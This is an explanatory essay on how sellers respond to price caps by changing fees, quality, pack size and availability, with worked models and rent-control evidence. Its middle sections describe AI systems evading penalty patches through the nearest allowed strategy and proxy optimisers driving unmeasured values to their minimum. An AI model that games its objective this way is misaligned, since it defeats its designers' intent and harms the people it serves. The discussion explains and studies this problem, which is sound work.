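# What sellers change when their prices are capped: fees, quality, pack size and availability

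## What a price limit covers and what it leaves free

A price cap is a legal or contractual maximum on a stated price. Governments have imposed price caps since ancient times. *Price Controls*, an Econlib encyclopaedia entry by the economic historian Hugh Rockoff, describes how medieval authorities fixed the price of bread and, more recently, American ones fixed petrol prices and New York City apartment rents. A cap is binding when the seller would otherwise charge more. In the textbook account, a binding cap causes a shortage because buyers want more at the lower price and sellers supply less. The good then has to be allocated by something other than price, such as a queue, a coupon or the seller's choice of customer. Economists call this rationing.

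Sellers can change the good itself, which the textbook diagram treats as fixed. A landlord barred from raising the rent can put off painting, and a shop barred from raising the price of a chocolate bar can sell a smaller one. Both are examples of displacement, in which a seller changes one feature of an offer because a rule limits another. The amount of displacement varies a good deal from market to market and has to be measured.

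### An offer is a bundle

A person who rents an apartment agrees to a monthly rent, a deposit, some fees, a floor area, a standard of repair and a lease length, perhaps after months on a waiting list. The landlord has also picked that tenant over other applicants. The rent is the headline price, the price a seller advertises first and buyers compare, before fees and conditions. A price limit usually covers only the headline price. Any feature the limit does not cover is an unregulated dimension of the offer, and the seller may be able to change it to cut costs or bring in more money.

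The standard examples come from wartime controls. Rockoff writes that in the United States during the Second World War, producers added fat to hamburger, and the government tried without success to stop clothing manufacturers from dropping their cheaper lines. In the First World War, shoppers who wanted wheat flour at the official price often had to buy rye or potato flour with it.

The buyer's time belongs in the bundle too. Rockoff gives an example from 1979, when the US government held petrol at about $1.00 a gallon. Suppose the market price would have been $1.20. A driver who buys ten gallons saves $2.00 at the pump. If she queues for half an hour and values her time at $8.00 an hour, the queue costs her $4.00, and her true price is $1.40 a gallon. Unlike a fee, the $4.00 does not go to the petrol station.

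*The Upside-down Economics of Regulated and Otherwise Rigid Prices* (Mulligan and Tsui, 2016) builds a formal model on this view of goods. Mulligan and Tsui argue that practically everything for sale has non-price dimensions, including the time and place of delivery, durability, attached advertisements and package size. They cite the economist Yoram Barzel on American petrol stations under price controls, which sold lower-octane fuel, left out additives, shortened their opening hours and insisted on cash. A station that did all four still complied with the cap. Sellers can have a lot of room for such changes. A landlord, for example, can trim spending on bought-in goods and services and on repairs and maintenance. In 2006, these made up almost half the value of American rented housing, according to the national accounts that Mulligan and Tsui use, with depreciation standing in for normal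 repairs and maintenance.

A price cap has to be set per unit, and the unit is rarely exactly what the buyer wants. A per-ounce cap on vegetables applies to the ounces on the scale, while the shopper cares about the ounces fit to eat, so a grocer can comply by spending less on sorting the stock and keeping it fresh. Japan capped the price of a doctor's visit, and doctors there often told patients to come back and often split an injection in half so that it took two visits.

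### Law, display and code

Under California's rule against price gouging, once a government declares an emergency, businesses may not raise the price of rent, food, petrol, hotel rooms and various other things by more than 10%. Much of the official guidance concerns things other than the rent. According to Los Angeles County's *Price Gouging*, a page for residents, a landlord cannot justify a larger increase by adding gardening, cleaning or utilities, or by offering a shorter lease. Evicting a tenant and re-letting above the limit is a separate offence. An owner who switches a nightly let to a monthly one faces a different ceiling, 160% of a fair market value set by the federal housing department. The drafters evidently tried to anticipate what landlords might change to get around the cap, but they deliberately left one option open. The statute, in the text that FindLaw carries, permits a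 larger increase if the landlord can prove that it pays for repairs or additions beyond normal maintenance.

British ministers have taken the same approach to ticket resale. Their bill, due in Parliament within weeks, would ban reselling a ticket for more than its original price plus unavoidable fees. It would also cap the service fees of resale platforms "to prevent the price limit being undermined", according to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Ticket touting to be banned as Prime Minister accelerates law* (2026).

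The way prices are compared and displayed can hold down a headline price even where no law caps it. Ellison and Ellison (2009), in *Search, Obfuscation, and Price Elasticities on the Internet*, studied small computer-parts retailers that found most of their customers through Pricewatch, a website that listed offers from cheapest to most expensive. For one firm's lowest-quality memory modules, they estimated a demand elasticity of −20 or more, meaning that a 1% price rise reduced sales by roughly a fifth. The firm was free to charge more, but it would have sold almost nothing if it had.

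Pricewatch at first sorted its lists by the price of the item alone, and retailers commonly listed a module at $1 and revealed a $40 shipping and handling charge at checkout. This is drip pricing, in which the seller shows a low first price and adds mandatory fees later in the purchase. Pricewatch responded by requiring every retailer to offer ground shipping for no more than $11, and it added a column for the charge. Many retailers then set their fee at $11. Some left the column blank, and one stated on its website that orders sent by standard ground shipping got lower priority and might take two weeks to arrive. Pricewatch later sorted by the price including shipping. Ellison and Ellison thought this was working, at least for customers content with ground delivery, but the ranking still did not include the other terms of sale. Retailers sold cheap modules with no warranty and a 20% restocking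 fee on returns, or used them as bait to sell a more expensive module.

Price sensitivity this extreme would, on a simple calculation, allow markups of 3% to 6%, but the firm's average markup on memory modules was about 12%.

Software can also impose a price limit. During the Los Angeles wildfires of January 2025, the lodging platform Airbnb began blocking large price increases in Los Angeles and Ventura counties. Hosts who tried to raise prices more than 10% above their pre-emergency level would get an error message, the company announced in *The actions we're taking on pricing in LA*. It also told one host by email that it might roll prices back to their level before 7 January, according to Skift's *Airbnb Cracks Down on Price Gouging During LA Fires* (2025). The 10% check was close to the legal rule because it compared the new price with a fixed starting point.

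Guesty, a firm that sells software to property managers, describes a different kind of check, which limits the size of each price increase but not the total. According to its help page *Price increase restrictions for Airbnb listings in Los Angeles*, a host may raise a price by up to 10% in a single update. Guesty advises waiting at least 24 hours between updates and gives a timetable for going from $100 a night to $200 in eight updates over two weeks, starting with $109 on Monday, $120 on Wednesday and $132 on Friday. (The step from $109 to $120 is slightly over 10%.) In a declared emergency, the statute would still forbid the doubling, even though the software allows it.

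A price limit can also fail to cover a price because of who sets it. The Los Angeles City Attorney sued Airbnb in July 2025, alleging unlawful increases at 2,600 or more properties during the fires. Airbnb argued that hosts set the prices. The City Attorney contends that Airbnb sets them whenever a host has turned on Smart Pricing, the platform's tool for adjusting prices to demand. A court has let the case proceed but has not yet decided who is right, according to the City Attorney's announcement, *City Attorney Hydee Feldstein Soto's Lawsuit Against Airbnb over Wildfire-Related Price Gouging* (2026).

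### Fees and small packs without a cap

A fee or a smaller pack doesn't necessarily mean that a price is capped. American food companies face no limit on what they may charge, yet they practise shrinkflation, reducing the quantity in a pack while keeping its price. They do it to cover rising costs or to increase profit, according to GAO's *Consumer Prices* (2025), a study by the US Congress's audit office. Research that the office reviewed suggests that shrinkflation is profitable partly because buyers react less to a smaller pack than to an equivalent price rise.

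The measured effect of shrinking packs on prices depends on what researchers count. GAO found that shrinking packs added less than a tenth of a percentage point to overall US consumer prices between 2019 and 2024, but 1.6 points for cereal and 3.0 points for household paper. UMass Amherst describes research that found a much larger effect for food, where ignoring pack size would have understated inflation by 3.7 points over seven years. Part of the gap comes from definitions. GAO counted existing products that got smaller, but fewer than 0.5% of products in the UMass data did that, and most of the decline in pack size came from new, smaller products replacing old ones.

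Showing displacement requires a counterfactual, an estimate of what the seller would have done without the limit. Researchers usually get one by comparing sellers under a cap with similar sellers outside it, before and after the cap takes effect. Suppose cereal packs shrink by 5% in a region with a cap and by 3% in a neighbouring region without one. If pack sizes in the two regions would otherwise have changed alike, displacement accounts for about two of the five percentage points. Displacement can also occur when packs stay the same size, if falling costs would otherwise have led manufacturers to enlarge them.

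The same difficulty affects the recovery share, the fraction of the revenue lost to a limit that the seller regains by changing other parts of the offer. Both the loss and the gain are measured against a situation that nobody observed. Pricewatch offers only suggestive evidence. Many retailers moved their shipping fees to $11 once the site made that the maximum, which links the fees to the site's rules, but Ellison and Ellison had no comparison group of similar retailers who sold without a ranking.

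### The nearest unblocked strategy

*Nearest unblocked strategy*, an article by the AI-safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky for the online encyclopaedia Arbital, describes the same pattern in advanced AI in more abstract terms. When an option is forbidden, the nearest unblocked strategy is the most similar option that serves the same goal and is still allowed. Suppose an AI scores every plan by a measure *U*, and the highest-scoring plan is some *X* its programmers dislike. They subtract a penalty *P* from the score of any plan that fits their description of *X*. The AI now picks the best plan that escapes the penalty, which may be an *X′* that differs from *X* only enough to fall outside that description.

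Arbital gives the example of an AI with the goal of making people happy. It plans to give them heroin, so the programmers penalise heroin. It turns to cocaine, so they penalise every drug on the schedule of prohibited substances. It then considers how to invent a drug that is not on the schedule. Between patches the AI may behave very well, because the penalty has removed the only bad option it could find. The problem returns when the AI becomes more capable and finds more options, so good behaviour after a patch is weak evidence that the patch was complete.

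The article gives three preconditions. First, the AI must be conducting a goal-directed search, so that whatever led it to recommend *X* also leads it to recommend things like *X*. Second, the space of options must be too rich for anyone to check all the neighbours of *X*. Noughts and crosses fails this test because a player who may not take the centre square has no other square that is almost the centre. Third, the programmers must lack a complete statement of what they want. Chess fails this test because a program can recognise checkmate exactly, so nobody has to keep patching its definition of winning.

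Sellers under a price cap often meet all three. The Arbital article concedes that people are a poor analogy for mathematical algorithms, but notes that when they expect no penalty for obeying the letter of a law over its spirit, they very often move from an outlawed strategy to a similar one that barely complies. It gives no figures for "very often". Mulligan and Tsui describe a closely matching case from the wartime candy bar market. Regulators considered tying a bar's ceiling price to the weight printed on its wrapper, but bars had weighed more than the wrapper stated, so manufacturers could shrink them and still comply.

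Paul Christiano, another AI-safety researcher, objected in the comments printed with the article. He thought it unlikely that anyone would ever build a system to maximise a target minus some ad hoc penalties, because "that looks totally doomed". He argued that if what we want is hard to define explicitly, we have to build a system that doesn't maximise anything explicitly defined. He thought this agreed with the article's basic view more than it disagreed, and he expected reasonable designers to be working on something better. Yudkowsky replied that they might really disagree about whether advanced systems will take the maximum of anything over a rich space. Christiano had in mind "approval agents", which choose the actions a human overseer would rate highly. Yudkowsky bet that these would also turn out to maximise once somebody spelled out how they worked, and he promised to state in the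 article that the problem depends on such maximising.

*Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches*, a later post on the forum LessWrong, asks whether an AI could learn the missing prohibitions from enough sample patches, and leaves the question open. One commenter doubted the premise because people who write patches for real systems know when to stop patching and repair the model.

Christiano's prediction was about AI systems meant to serve human values in general. In pricing, the design that it suggests will fail is ordinary practice. *Robust Dynamic Pricing and Admission Control with Fairness Guarantees* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a controller for congested services such as ride-hailing that maximises revenue while keeping the queue below a maximum length and an "unfairness index" below a threshold. In *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Pricing* (2026),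 each simulated seller learns to maximise profit by choosing a price between a fixed minimum and a fixed maximum. Revenue and profit are proxy objectives, which are measurable targets given to an optimiser in place of everything its principal cares about.

The second precondition is the main reason these two systems are tame. The simulated sellers can change only their prices, so they cannot respond to a price limit by changing something else. Chen and colleagues' controller sets both the price and the rate at which it admits customers. Its unfairness index counts the customers who give up before they are served but not how long they waited, although they note that a fuller index could include waiting time. A seller that can also add fees, rewrite the terms and choose its customers has many more ways to respond to a price limit.

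## Why a profit-maximiser changes what is not limited: a worked example

Consider a seller with no competitors who chooses a price *p* and a quality level *q*. Buyers want Q = 100 + 10q − p units, so one more point of quality attracts as many sales as a price cut of 10. Each unit costs 20 + q²/2 to make. Profit is the margin on a unit times the number of units sold:

(p − 20 − q²/2) × (100 + 10q − p)

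At the most profitable price and quality, a small change in either leaves profit unchanged. Raising the price by 1 earns 1 more on each of the Q units and loses one sale worth p − c, where *c* is unit cost, so the best price satisfies Q = p − c. Raising quality by one point brings in ten sales, each worth p − c, and adds about *q* to the cost of every unit, so the best quality satisfies 10(p − c) = qQ. Since p − c equals Q, this reduces to q = 10. Unit cost is then 70 and demand is 200 − p, so the price is 135. The seller sells 65 units at a margin of 65 and earns 4,225. Buyers' surplus, the total buyers would have been willing to pay minus what they did pay, is Q²/2 with this demand curve, or 2,112.5.

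Now a regulator caps the price at 60. The seller can no longer choose the price, so only the condition for quality remains. With p = 60, this condition becomes 10(40 − q²/2) = q(40 + 10q), which simplifies to 3q² + 8q − 80 = 0. The positive solution is q = 4. Unit cost falls to 28, and the seller sells 80 units and earns 2,560. Buyers' surplus rises to 3,200.

The seller cuts quality because the cap has reduced the profit on an extra sale. At the old quality of 10, a unit costs 70 to make and sells for 60, so every sale loses money. As quality falls, the profit per unit rises but some buyers leave. These two effects balance at q = 4. Another point of quality would bring in ten more sales at a profit of 32 each, or 320 in total, but it would also add about 4 to the cost of each of the 80 units, which is also 320.

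| Rule | Total price | Quality | Unit cost | Units sold | Profit | Buyers' surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | 135 | 10 | 70 | 65 | 4,225 | 2,112.5 |
| Cap of 60 | 60 | 4 | 28 | 80 | 2,560 | 3,200 |
| Cap of 60, quality at least 8 | 60 | 8 | 52 | 120 | 960 | 7,200 |
| Cap of 60, quality at least 10 | seller withdraws | – | – | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cap of 60, fee of 75 allowed | 135 | 10 | 70 | 65 | 4,225 | 2,112.5 |

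Buyers gain 1,087.5 from the cap even though quality falls by more than half. They would have gained much more if quality had stayed at 10, buying 140 units at 60 for a surplus of 9,800. But the seller would have lost 1,400, so this outcome would have required a subsidy. Tightening the cap doesn't help buyers much. At a cap of 35, quality drops to about 1.7 and the seller's profit to about 1,112, while buyers' surplus reaches only 3,335, close to the most that a cap alone can deliver in this market.

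### Adding a second limit

Suppose the regulator also requires a quality of at least 8. The seller would prefer a lower quality, so it supplies exactly 8. Unit cost is 52 and the margin is 8. Buyers' surplus more than doubles, to 7,200. The seller still earns 960 and stays in business.

A quality floor of 10, the level buyers had before the cap, raises unit cost to 70, and the seller withdraws. The seller breaks even at a quality of about 8.94, where buyers' surplus is almost 8,380. Just above that level the seller withdraws and the surplus falls to zero. A regulator who knows the seller's costs only roughly therefore risks driving the seller out by setting the floor close to the best level. Regulators of electricity and telephone companies have had to set floors of this kind.

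A mandatory fee of 75 completely undoes the cap if buyers see it in full before they decide, because they respond to a total of 135 exactly as they did to a price of 135. The split between price and fee does not affect the seller's calculation, so quality returns to 10 and the outcome is the same as without a cap. (Buyers who overlook a fee behave differently, as the evidence on ticket and lodging fees shows.) If the rules limited the fee to 40, the total could not exceed 100. Quality would then settle at about 7.3 and revenue at about 7,303. Revenue is 8,775 without a cap and 4,800 with the cap and no fee, so the limited fee has a recovery share of 63%.

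The recovery share is a poor measure of the quality cut. At a price of 60 and the old quality, the seller would have had revenue of 8,400 and a loss of 1,400. Cutting quality to 4 lowers revenue to 4,800 but lowers costs by more, so the seller makes a profit of 2,560. Someone who looked only at revenue would see no recovery.

### Spence on the quality a monopolist supplies

Michael Spence worked out the general case in *Monopoly, Quality, and Regulation* (1975). A monopolist that is free to set its price judges an improvement by its value to the marginal buyer, the one who would leave if the price rose slightly, because that value determines how much more the monopolist can charge. The benefit to society depends on the average value across all buyers. The monopolist therefore supplies too little quality for the quantity it sells if the marginal buyer cares less about quality than the average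 buyer does, and too much if the marginal buyer cares more.

In the worked example, every buyer values a point of quality at 10, so the marginal and average valuations are equal. The uncapped seller therefore supplies the efficient quality and causes harm only through its price. This presents the monopolist favourably, and a cap could do better or worse in a market where the two valuations differ.

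Once the price is fixed, the seller is certain to choose too little quality. The seller stops improving the product when more quality would no longer add to profit, even though buyers would still gain from it. Under the cap of 60, raising quality from 4 to 5 would reduce the seller's profit by 85 and benefit buyers by 850. This gap is why a quality floor can do so much good, at least until the seller has no profit left.

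### Who gets the value that the cap leaves unpriced

The seller in the example serves everyone who wants to buy at 60. Many capped sellers have too little stock to do that, and buyers would pay more than the cap for it. Steven Cheung's *A Theory of Price Control* (1974) calls the difference between what buyers would pay and the cap non-exclusive income, because the rule takes it from the seller without giving anyone else a clear right to it. Buyers can't compete for the stock on price, but they can compete in other ways, such as queuing or accepting a worse product. Cheung argued that this competition wastes some of the income and that buyers and sellers will look for the arrangement that wastes least.

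Yoram Barzel described the same value as lying in the "public domain". *The public domain* (Barzel, 2012) starts from the proposition that nobody ever defines property rights perfectly, so some valuable things always lie there. People capture them by waiting or by racing one another, and *Capture in the Public Domain* (Barzel and Allen, 2023) applies both methods to price controls. *Yoram Barzel* (2024), a memorial essay by Rosolino Candela, discusses the American petrol controls of the 1970s. In its account, the control leaves the seller with the value of the petrol up to the controlled price, and drivers compete for the rest by queuing, which benefits nobody. The station and customers who would rather not wait can both do better if it sells them petrol together with something else, such as lubrication.

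The driver in Rockoff's petrol example, who loses $4.00 worth of time in a half-hour queue, would gain from such a deal if she overpaid for lubrication by less than $4.00 and got to the pump at once. The station would collect value that she would otherwise have lost by waiting. Candela writes that cars were better lubricated during the shortage than before or after it, though he gives no figures.

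On this view, sellers partly undo the waste a cap causes when they add fees and tied sales. These defeat the purpose of the cap, since the seller gets the money back, but they waste less than a queue does. Whether a regulator should welcome them depends on whether the cap was meant to help buyers or only to avoid waste.

Mulligan and Tsui doubt that waste is the usual outcome. In their model a price ceiling causes no shortage, because sellers would rather cut quality in ways that save money and buyers would rather have a poor product than none. Making customers wait can be one of these quality cuts. A shop that holds less stock runs out more often, so its customers wait, but it can save a good deal of money. A petrol station saves little when drivers queue. The disagreement is about whether the seller saves anything when its customers wait.

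### When a ceiling makes quality spiral

A monopolist can never gain from a price cap. The seller in the worked example could have charged 60 and offered a quality of 4 without a cap, but chose not to. Mulligan and Tsui show that competing sellers can gain as a group, and that quality can then collapse under a ceiling barely below the old price.

The paper's argument starts with a grocer who saves money by sorting vegetables less carefully. Suppose a family wants about ten edible ounces. If 80% of what the grocer sells is edible, the family must buy 12.5 ounces. If only half is edible, it must buy 20, so lower quality has increased the demand for raw vegetables. This happens when buyers can make up for poor quality by buying more and are reluctant to go without. In the paper's terms, the elasticity of substitution between quality and quantity must exceed the price elasticity of demand for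 the final service, here edible vegetables.

Under a price ceiling, each grocer cuts quality until a unit costs no more than the permitted price. Families then buy more ounces, and the extra demand pushes up the price of land and labour. This raises the cost of an ounce above the ceiling again, so every grocer has to make another cut. Mulligan and Tsui summarise this feedback with the market multiplier, β. When β is between 0 and 1, each round of cuts is smaller than the last, and the total fall in quality is 1/(1 − β) times the first cut, or twice the first cut if β is 0.5. When β is above 1, each round is larger than the last, and quality keeps falling until the market reaches a different equilibrium. That requires supply to be inelastic, meaning that extra output drives up costs sharply. If unit cost does not depend on how much the industry produces, as in the worked example, there is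 no feedback.

An appendix to the paper gives a case with β = 24/23, just above 1. Without regulation, buyers purchase 0.75 units at a price of 0.25 and a quality of 1. When the price is held at 0.25, supply equals demand at three combinations of quantity and quality. The original combination is now unstable. Of the two stable ones, one is very close to the original, and the other has a quality of only 0.36, with about 0.84 units sold. If the market moves to that low-quality combination, buyers purchase 12% more units at the same price but get 60% less service. The functions in the appendix imply that buyers' surplus then falls from 0.28 to under 0.05, while producers' surplus rises from 0.10 to 0.14.

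Producers gain because the ceiling weakens, for all of them, the competition that had been forcing each to spend money on quality. They gain when β > 1/(1 + θ), where θ measures how easily the industry can obtain more of the inputs that go into quality. If θ = 1, they gain whenever β is above one half, so they can benefit without any spiral.

These results depend on buyers choosing how many units to buy. Spence assumed that each buyer buys at most one unit and called the assumption inessential. Mulligan and Tsui disagree, and say this assumption explains why their results for competitive markets differ from his. A family that rents exactly one flat cannot respond to poor upkeep by renting two, so the grocery example applies to housing only if tenants can vary something else, such as how long they stay.

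The evidence for spirals is thin. Mulligan and Tsui report that when the United States deregulated cable television, prices, the number of channels and spending on programmes all rose, and that viewer ratings fell sharply after regulation returned. This supports the claim that capped sellers cut quality, but it provides little evidence on whether the decline fed on itself. They also point to Cuba, which caps the price of eggs at about 1.3 times the American producer price, while American shops charge about 3 times the producer price. Cubans buy eggs in trays of 30 without lids or refrigeration and eat about as many as the world average. However, the Cuban state controls the whole supply chain, so this is a weak test of a model of competing firms. Mulligan and Tsui acknowledge that few statistical studies have looked for the multiple resting points that their theory allows.

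### Paying for one task among several

A seller under a cap earns 60 per unit whatever the quality, much like a factory worker on piece rates. The standard treatment of such arrangements in incentive theory is *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991), which is about how to pay someone whose job has several parts when only some of them can be measured.

One of their cases is a homeowner who hires a building contractor. The homeowner can measure whether the work finishes on time, but not courtesy or attention to detail. The result depends mainly on three assumptions. The contractor cares only about his total effort, not how he divides it between the measured and unmeasured parts of the job. He will do a certain amount of work without extra pay. And the job is worth nothing to the homeowner if the contractor puts no effort into the unmeasured part.

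The best contract is then a fixed wage with no bonus for speed. Any bonus, however small, makes an hour spent on speed pay more than an hour spent on detail. Both hours take the same effort, so the contractor moves all his attention to speed and the job becomes worthless. Under a fixed wage he has no reason to prefer either and is willing to divide his time as the homeowner asks. Earlier theory explained weak incentives mainly by workers' dislike of risk, but this result holds even for a contractor who does not mind risk.

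The extreme result comes from assuming that effort is perfectly interchangeable between tasks. In the general model, a bonus for the measured task draws effort away from the other only if doing more of one makes the other harder. If teaching basic skills makes it easier to teach creative thinking, a bonus for test scores improves both. Whether the bonus displaces effort therefore depends on how the tasks affect each other, as well as on what the contract leaves out.

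The capped seller in the worked example stopped cutting quality at 4 because buyers could see the quality and would have left if it fell further. The contractor faces no such restraint, since his pay does not depend on the unmeasured work. Price limits can still do serious harm in contracts. Holmstrom and Milgrom cite a result by Farrell and Shapiro that a price clause may be worse than no contract at all, because it weakens the incentive to supply quality.

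Their main alternative to weak incentives is to restrict what the agent can do. Manufacturers who pay piece rates often inspect the work carefully so that they can reward volume without losing quality. Similarly, the quality floor stops a seller under the price cap from cutting quality below 8.

### Why an optimiser drives omitted attributes down

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) extends the comparison to AI. An AI designer, like someone drafting a contract, has to turn an intention into rules that can be implemented, and the rules never cover everything. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) prove what happens when the AI optimises an incomplete version of what the designer intended.

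In the model, the world has L attributes, all of which a human values. Each attribute has a minimum level, and all of them share a budget, so having more of one leaves less room for the others. The human gives the machine a proxy objective that rises with J of the attributes, where J is less than L, and ignores the rest. The machine then raises the proxy's value step by step until it approaches the feasible maximum.

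Their first theorem is that if this process settles down, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum. If an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the machine could lower it a little and use the freed budget to raise an attribute that the proxy counts. That would raise the proxy, so the process could not yet have settled. The proxy doesn't have to penalise the omitted attribute for this to happen, because lowering that attribute frees budget without reducing the proxy.

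Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a system that recommends online content. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and the squares of the four can add up to at most 100. The system's proxy counts only revenue and engagement. Suppose these two start at 1 each, diversity and well-being start at 7 each, and nothing can go below zero. Total value, the sum of the four, is then 16. As the system shifts resources towards the proxy, value first rises to 20, with all four attributes at 5, and anyone checking at that point would conclude that the system was working well. Value then falls to about 14.1 as diversity and well-being drop to zero.

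The paper notes that an attribute at its minimum is not always a disaster, and a second theorem gives conditions under which it is. Roughly, pushing the world far enough in any direction must make it either impossible or undesirable. (Formally, for every level of utility, the set of feasible states with at least that much utility must be compact.) Then, for any incomplete proxy and any level of utility, however low, optimisation eventually pushes the human's utility to that level or below, provided that some omitted attribute can fall far enough. The compactness condition can be expected to hold mainly because of diminishing returns. The more of an attribute people already have, the less another unit of the budget spent on it is worth to them.

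The "provided" condition matters a great deal for a seller. Losing all the diversity in a news feed is bad, but the harm is limited. A landlord who stops spending on repairs may eventually leave the building unsafe.

Profit also differs from the proxies in the theorem because it responds to quality that buyers can see. Suppose instead that buyers cannot judge quality until after they have paid, and never buy again. The seller in the worked example then has no reason to supply any quality, and *q* goes to zero, as the theorem predicts. Buyers who expect this want only 100 − p units, and the seller's best price is 60 even without a cap, so the cap no longer binds and displaces nothing. Buyers' surplus is only 800.

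Listing every attribute would not be enough if the weights were wrong. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives an example in which an agent should reach a goal worth a large reward M, but the proxy mistakenly adds M/20 for standing on a stepping stone along the way. After reaching the goal, the agent must spend a very long time in an ordinary state before it can try again. Its average reward under the proxy is therefore higher if it stays on the stepping stone for ever, and the designer loses nearly all of the intended reward because of a small error in the proxy.

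Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider two remedies. If the machine can hold every omitted attribute at its starting level, any gain in a suitably chosen proxy also benefits the human, but they admit this is hard when the omitted attributes are numerous and unknown. The human can also replace the proxy at regular intervals, each time choosing the attributes that matter most relative to the resources they use. This works if the machine wastes nothing and changes the world slowly compared with the pace of the revisions. If the machine may waste resources, switching it off at once is the only policy that guarantees no loss.

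A quality floor applies the first remedy to a single attribute. But unlike the machine in the model, which keeps working under any restrictions, a seller can leave, as the one in the worked example does when the floor reaches 10.

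## Rent control: maintenance, conversions and furnished lets

"Rent control" covers a wide range of laws. In November 1943 the US government froze all rents in New York City at their levels from that March, and the authorities seldom raised controlled rents before 1970. San Francisco's 1979 law limits the yearly increase for a sitting tenant but lets the landlord charge the next tenant the market rent. Allowing this reset between tenants is called vacancy decontrol, and a system built on it is called tenancy rent control. Many laws also exempt new buildings or let landlords pass on the cost of improvements.

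The details of a rent control law determine how much a landlord loses by keeping a flat in repair, and how easily she can leave the controlled market by selling the flat or letting it under another kind of contract. Researchers have measured sales and conversions well and upkeep less well, while side payments and furnished lets are much harder to measure.

### What a repair earns under a cap

Suppose a flat needs new kitchen appliances, which cost $2,000 and last five years. On an open market, the flat would rent for $1,500 a month with them and $1,450 without. The table shows how much extra rent the landlord collects over the five years by replacing the appliances now, ignoring interest.

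| Rule | Extra rent | Covers the $2,000? |
|---|---|---|
| No cap | $3,000 | Yes |
| Cap of $1,480 | $1,800 | No |
| Cap of $1,400 | $0 | No |
| Cap of $1,400, plus 1/40 of the cost each month | $3,000 | Yes |
| Cap of $1,400, plus 1/60 of the cost each month | $2,000 | Just |
| Vacancy decontrol, tenant leaves in four years | $600 | No |

A cap only $20 below the market rent makes installing the new appliances unprofitable. At a cap of $1,400 they bring in no extra rent, because the flat lets for $1,400 with or without them. The capped monopolist in the earlier worked example stopped cutting quality when too many customers left, but a landlord with a queue of applicants can lose several of them and still fill the flat.

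Some laws restore the return on improvements by letting the landlord add part of the cost to the rent. Under rent stabilisation, the milder system that largely replaced New York's old freeze, a landlord could add one fortieth of the cost of an improvement to the monthly rent. In 2011 the state reduced this to one sixtieth in larger buildings. In the example, the reduction takes the landlord from a $1,000 gain to breaking even. A University of Chicago master's thesis by Tan links the 2011 change to lower housing quality in Manhattan. The formula also affects what landlords spend money on, since they can raise the rent for buying a new cooker but not for mending the old one.

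Under vacancy decontrol, the landlord does better to wait until the tenant leaves before buying appliances. Appliances bought now will have one year of life left by then, so they add only $600 to what the next tenant pays, while appliances bought on the day the tenant leaves add the full $3,000. Arnott and Shevyakhova (2014), in *Tenancy Rent Control and Credible Commitment in Maintenance*, model a landlord who lets to one tenant for two periods and then sells. Without control, spending on upkeep at the start raises the rent in both periods and the sale price. With control, the lease has already fixed both rents, so the same spending raises only the sale price. The landlord therefore spends less on upkeep and leaves more of it until the end of the tenancy.

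Both sides would be better off if the landlord could make a binding promise to maintain the flat. The tenant would then agree to a higher starting rent, and control would change only the timing of the payments. Without such a promise, a tenant who foresees the neglect offers less at the start. Arnott and Shevyakhova doubt that leases, reputation or housing codes can solve this. A landlord whose lease requires new appliances every ten years can install reconditioned ones. A tenant who complains has to document the neglect well enough to satisfy a court, and someone looking for a flat rarely knows how the landlord treated the last tenant. They assume in their model that these remedies fail completely, so the model doesn't test how well codes work.

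### How much upkeep falls

New York's rent freeze is the harshest case with good data. *Rent Controls and Rental Housing Quality* (Gyourko and Linneman, 1990) used a 1968 survey of 10,281 rented apartments in which census staff rated each building as sound, deteriorating or dilapidated. Of the controlled apartments, 31.3% were in buildings rated deteriorating or dilapidated, compared with 4.6% of the uncontrolled ones.

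Most of this 27-percentage-point gap reflects the age and type of the buildings. After Gyourko and Linneman adjusted for borough, age and height, an older Manhattan building of six storeys or fewer had a 54% chance of being sound if it was rent-controlled and 63% if it was not. For older Manhattan buildings of seven storeys or more, the difference was less than one percentage point.

Even the nine-point figure is uncertain. By 1968 the controls applied only to buildings from before February 1947, and the city had released some apartments in very small buildings and some with very high rents. The sample therefore contains only about a thousand uncontrolled apartments in older buildings, and landlords may have kept the expensive ones in better condition anyway. Gyourko and Linneman also report a four-point effect for buildings from 1947 to 1959, but that must be almost entirely extrapolation,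 because hardly any buildings of that age were controlled.

Tenants may do some of the work that landlords stop doing. Gyourko and Linneman describe control as a partial transfer of property rights, which gives a tenant with a cheap flat a reason to look after it. They found only a weak effect on the building as a whole. An extra $1,000 a year in rent savings was associated with a half-percentage-point increase in the chance that the building was sound. Tenants have little reason to pay for the upkeep of a shared stairwell, and the census staff usually could not see inside the flats, where tenants' own work would show.

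Massachusetts provides a cleaner test because rent control ended suddenly. A statewide vote in November 1994 abolished it by 51% to 49%, although voters in Cambridge, one of the cities that had it, voted about 60% to 40% to keep it. Sims (2007), in *Out of control*, compared housing in the Boston area before and after the change, using survey data from 1985 to 1998. He found that rent control had reduced rents substantially and worsened the condition of rented homes, mostly through minor physical damage. Rent control had little effect on new construction but encouraged owners to stop renting units out.

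In Cambridge, controlled flats typically rented for at least a quarter less than nearby uncontrolled ones, and by some estimates the discount was 40% or more. A tenant who got that discount in return for minor disrepair was probably much better off overall.

Other studies find even less deterioration. Tan lists Rydell and colleagues (1981) and Olsen (1988) among those that found a limited effect. *The impact of rent control on housing maintenance* (Kutty, 2007) argues that the usual prediction of decay is based on simple housing models and a very simple form of control that rarely occurs in practice.

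*Rent Control and Housing Neighborhood Quality* (2024) finds that doubling the number of controlled units in an area goes with 25% more cockroaches and 12% more broken plaster and chipped paint. The paper is on the website of the National Apartment Association, a landlords' group. These are correlations across American metropolitan areas. The same analysis also links rent control to serious crime and a worse opinion of local schools, which landlords' repair budgets can hardly explain. Cities with rent control probably differ from the others in many ways.

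Kholodilin (2024) tallied the findings of the whole rent control literature in *Rent Control*, a paper for the Institute of Economic Affairs, a British free-market think tank. He found 206 works, many of which examine more than one outcome.

| Outcome | Studies finding a fall | No effect | A rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rents of controlled homes | 56 | 6 | 3 |
| Housing quality | 15 | 5 | 0 |
| Supply of rented homes | 12 | 3 | 1 |
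| New construction | 11 | 4 | 1 |
| Tenants' mobility | 25 | 1 | 0 |
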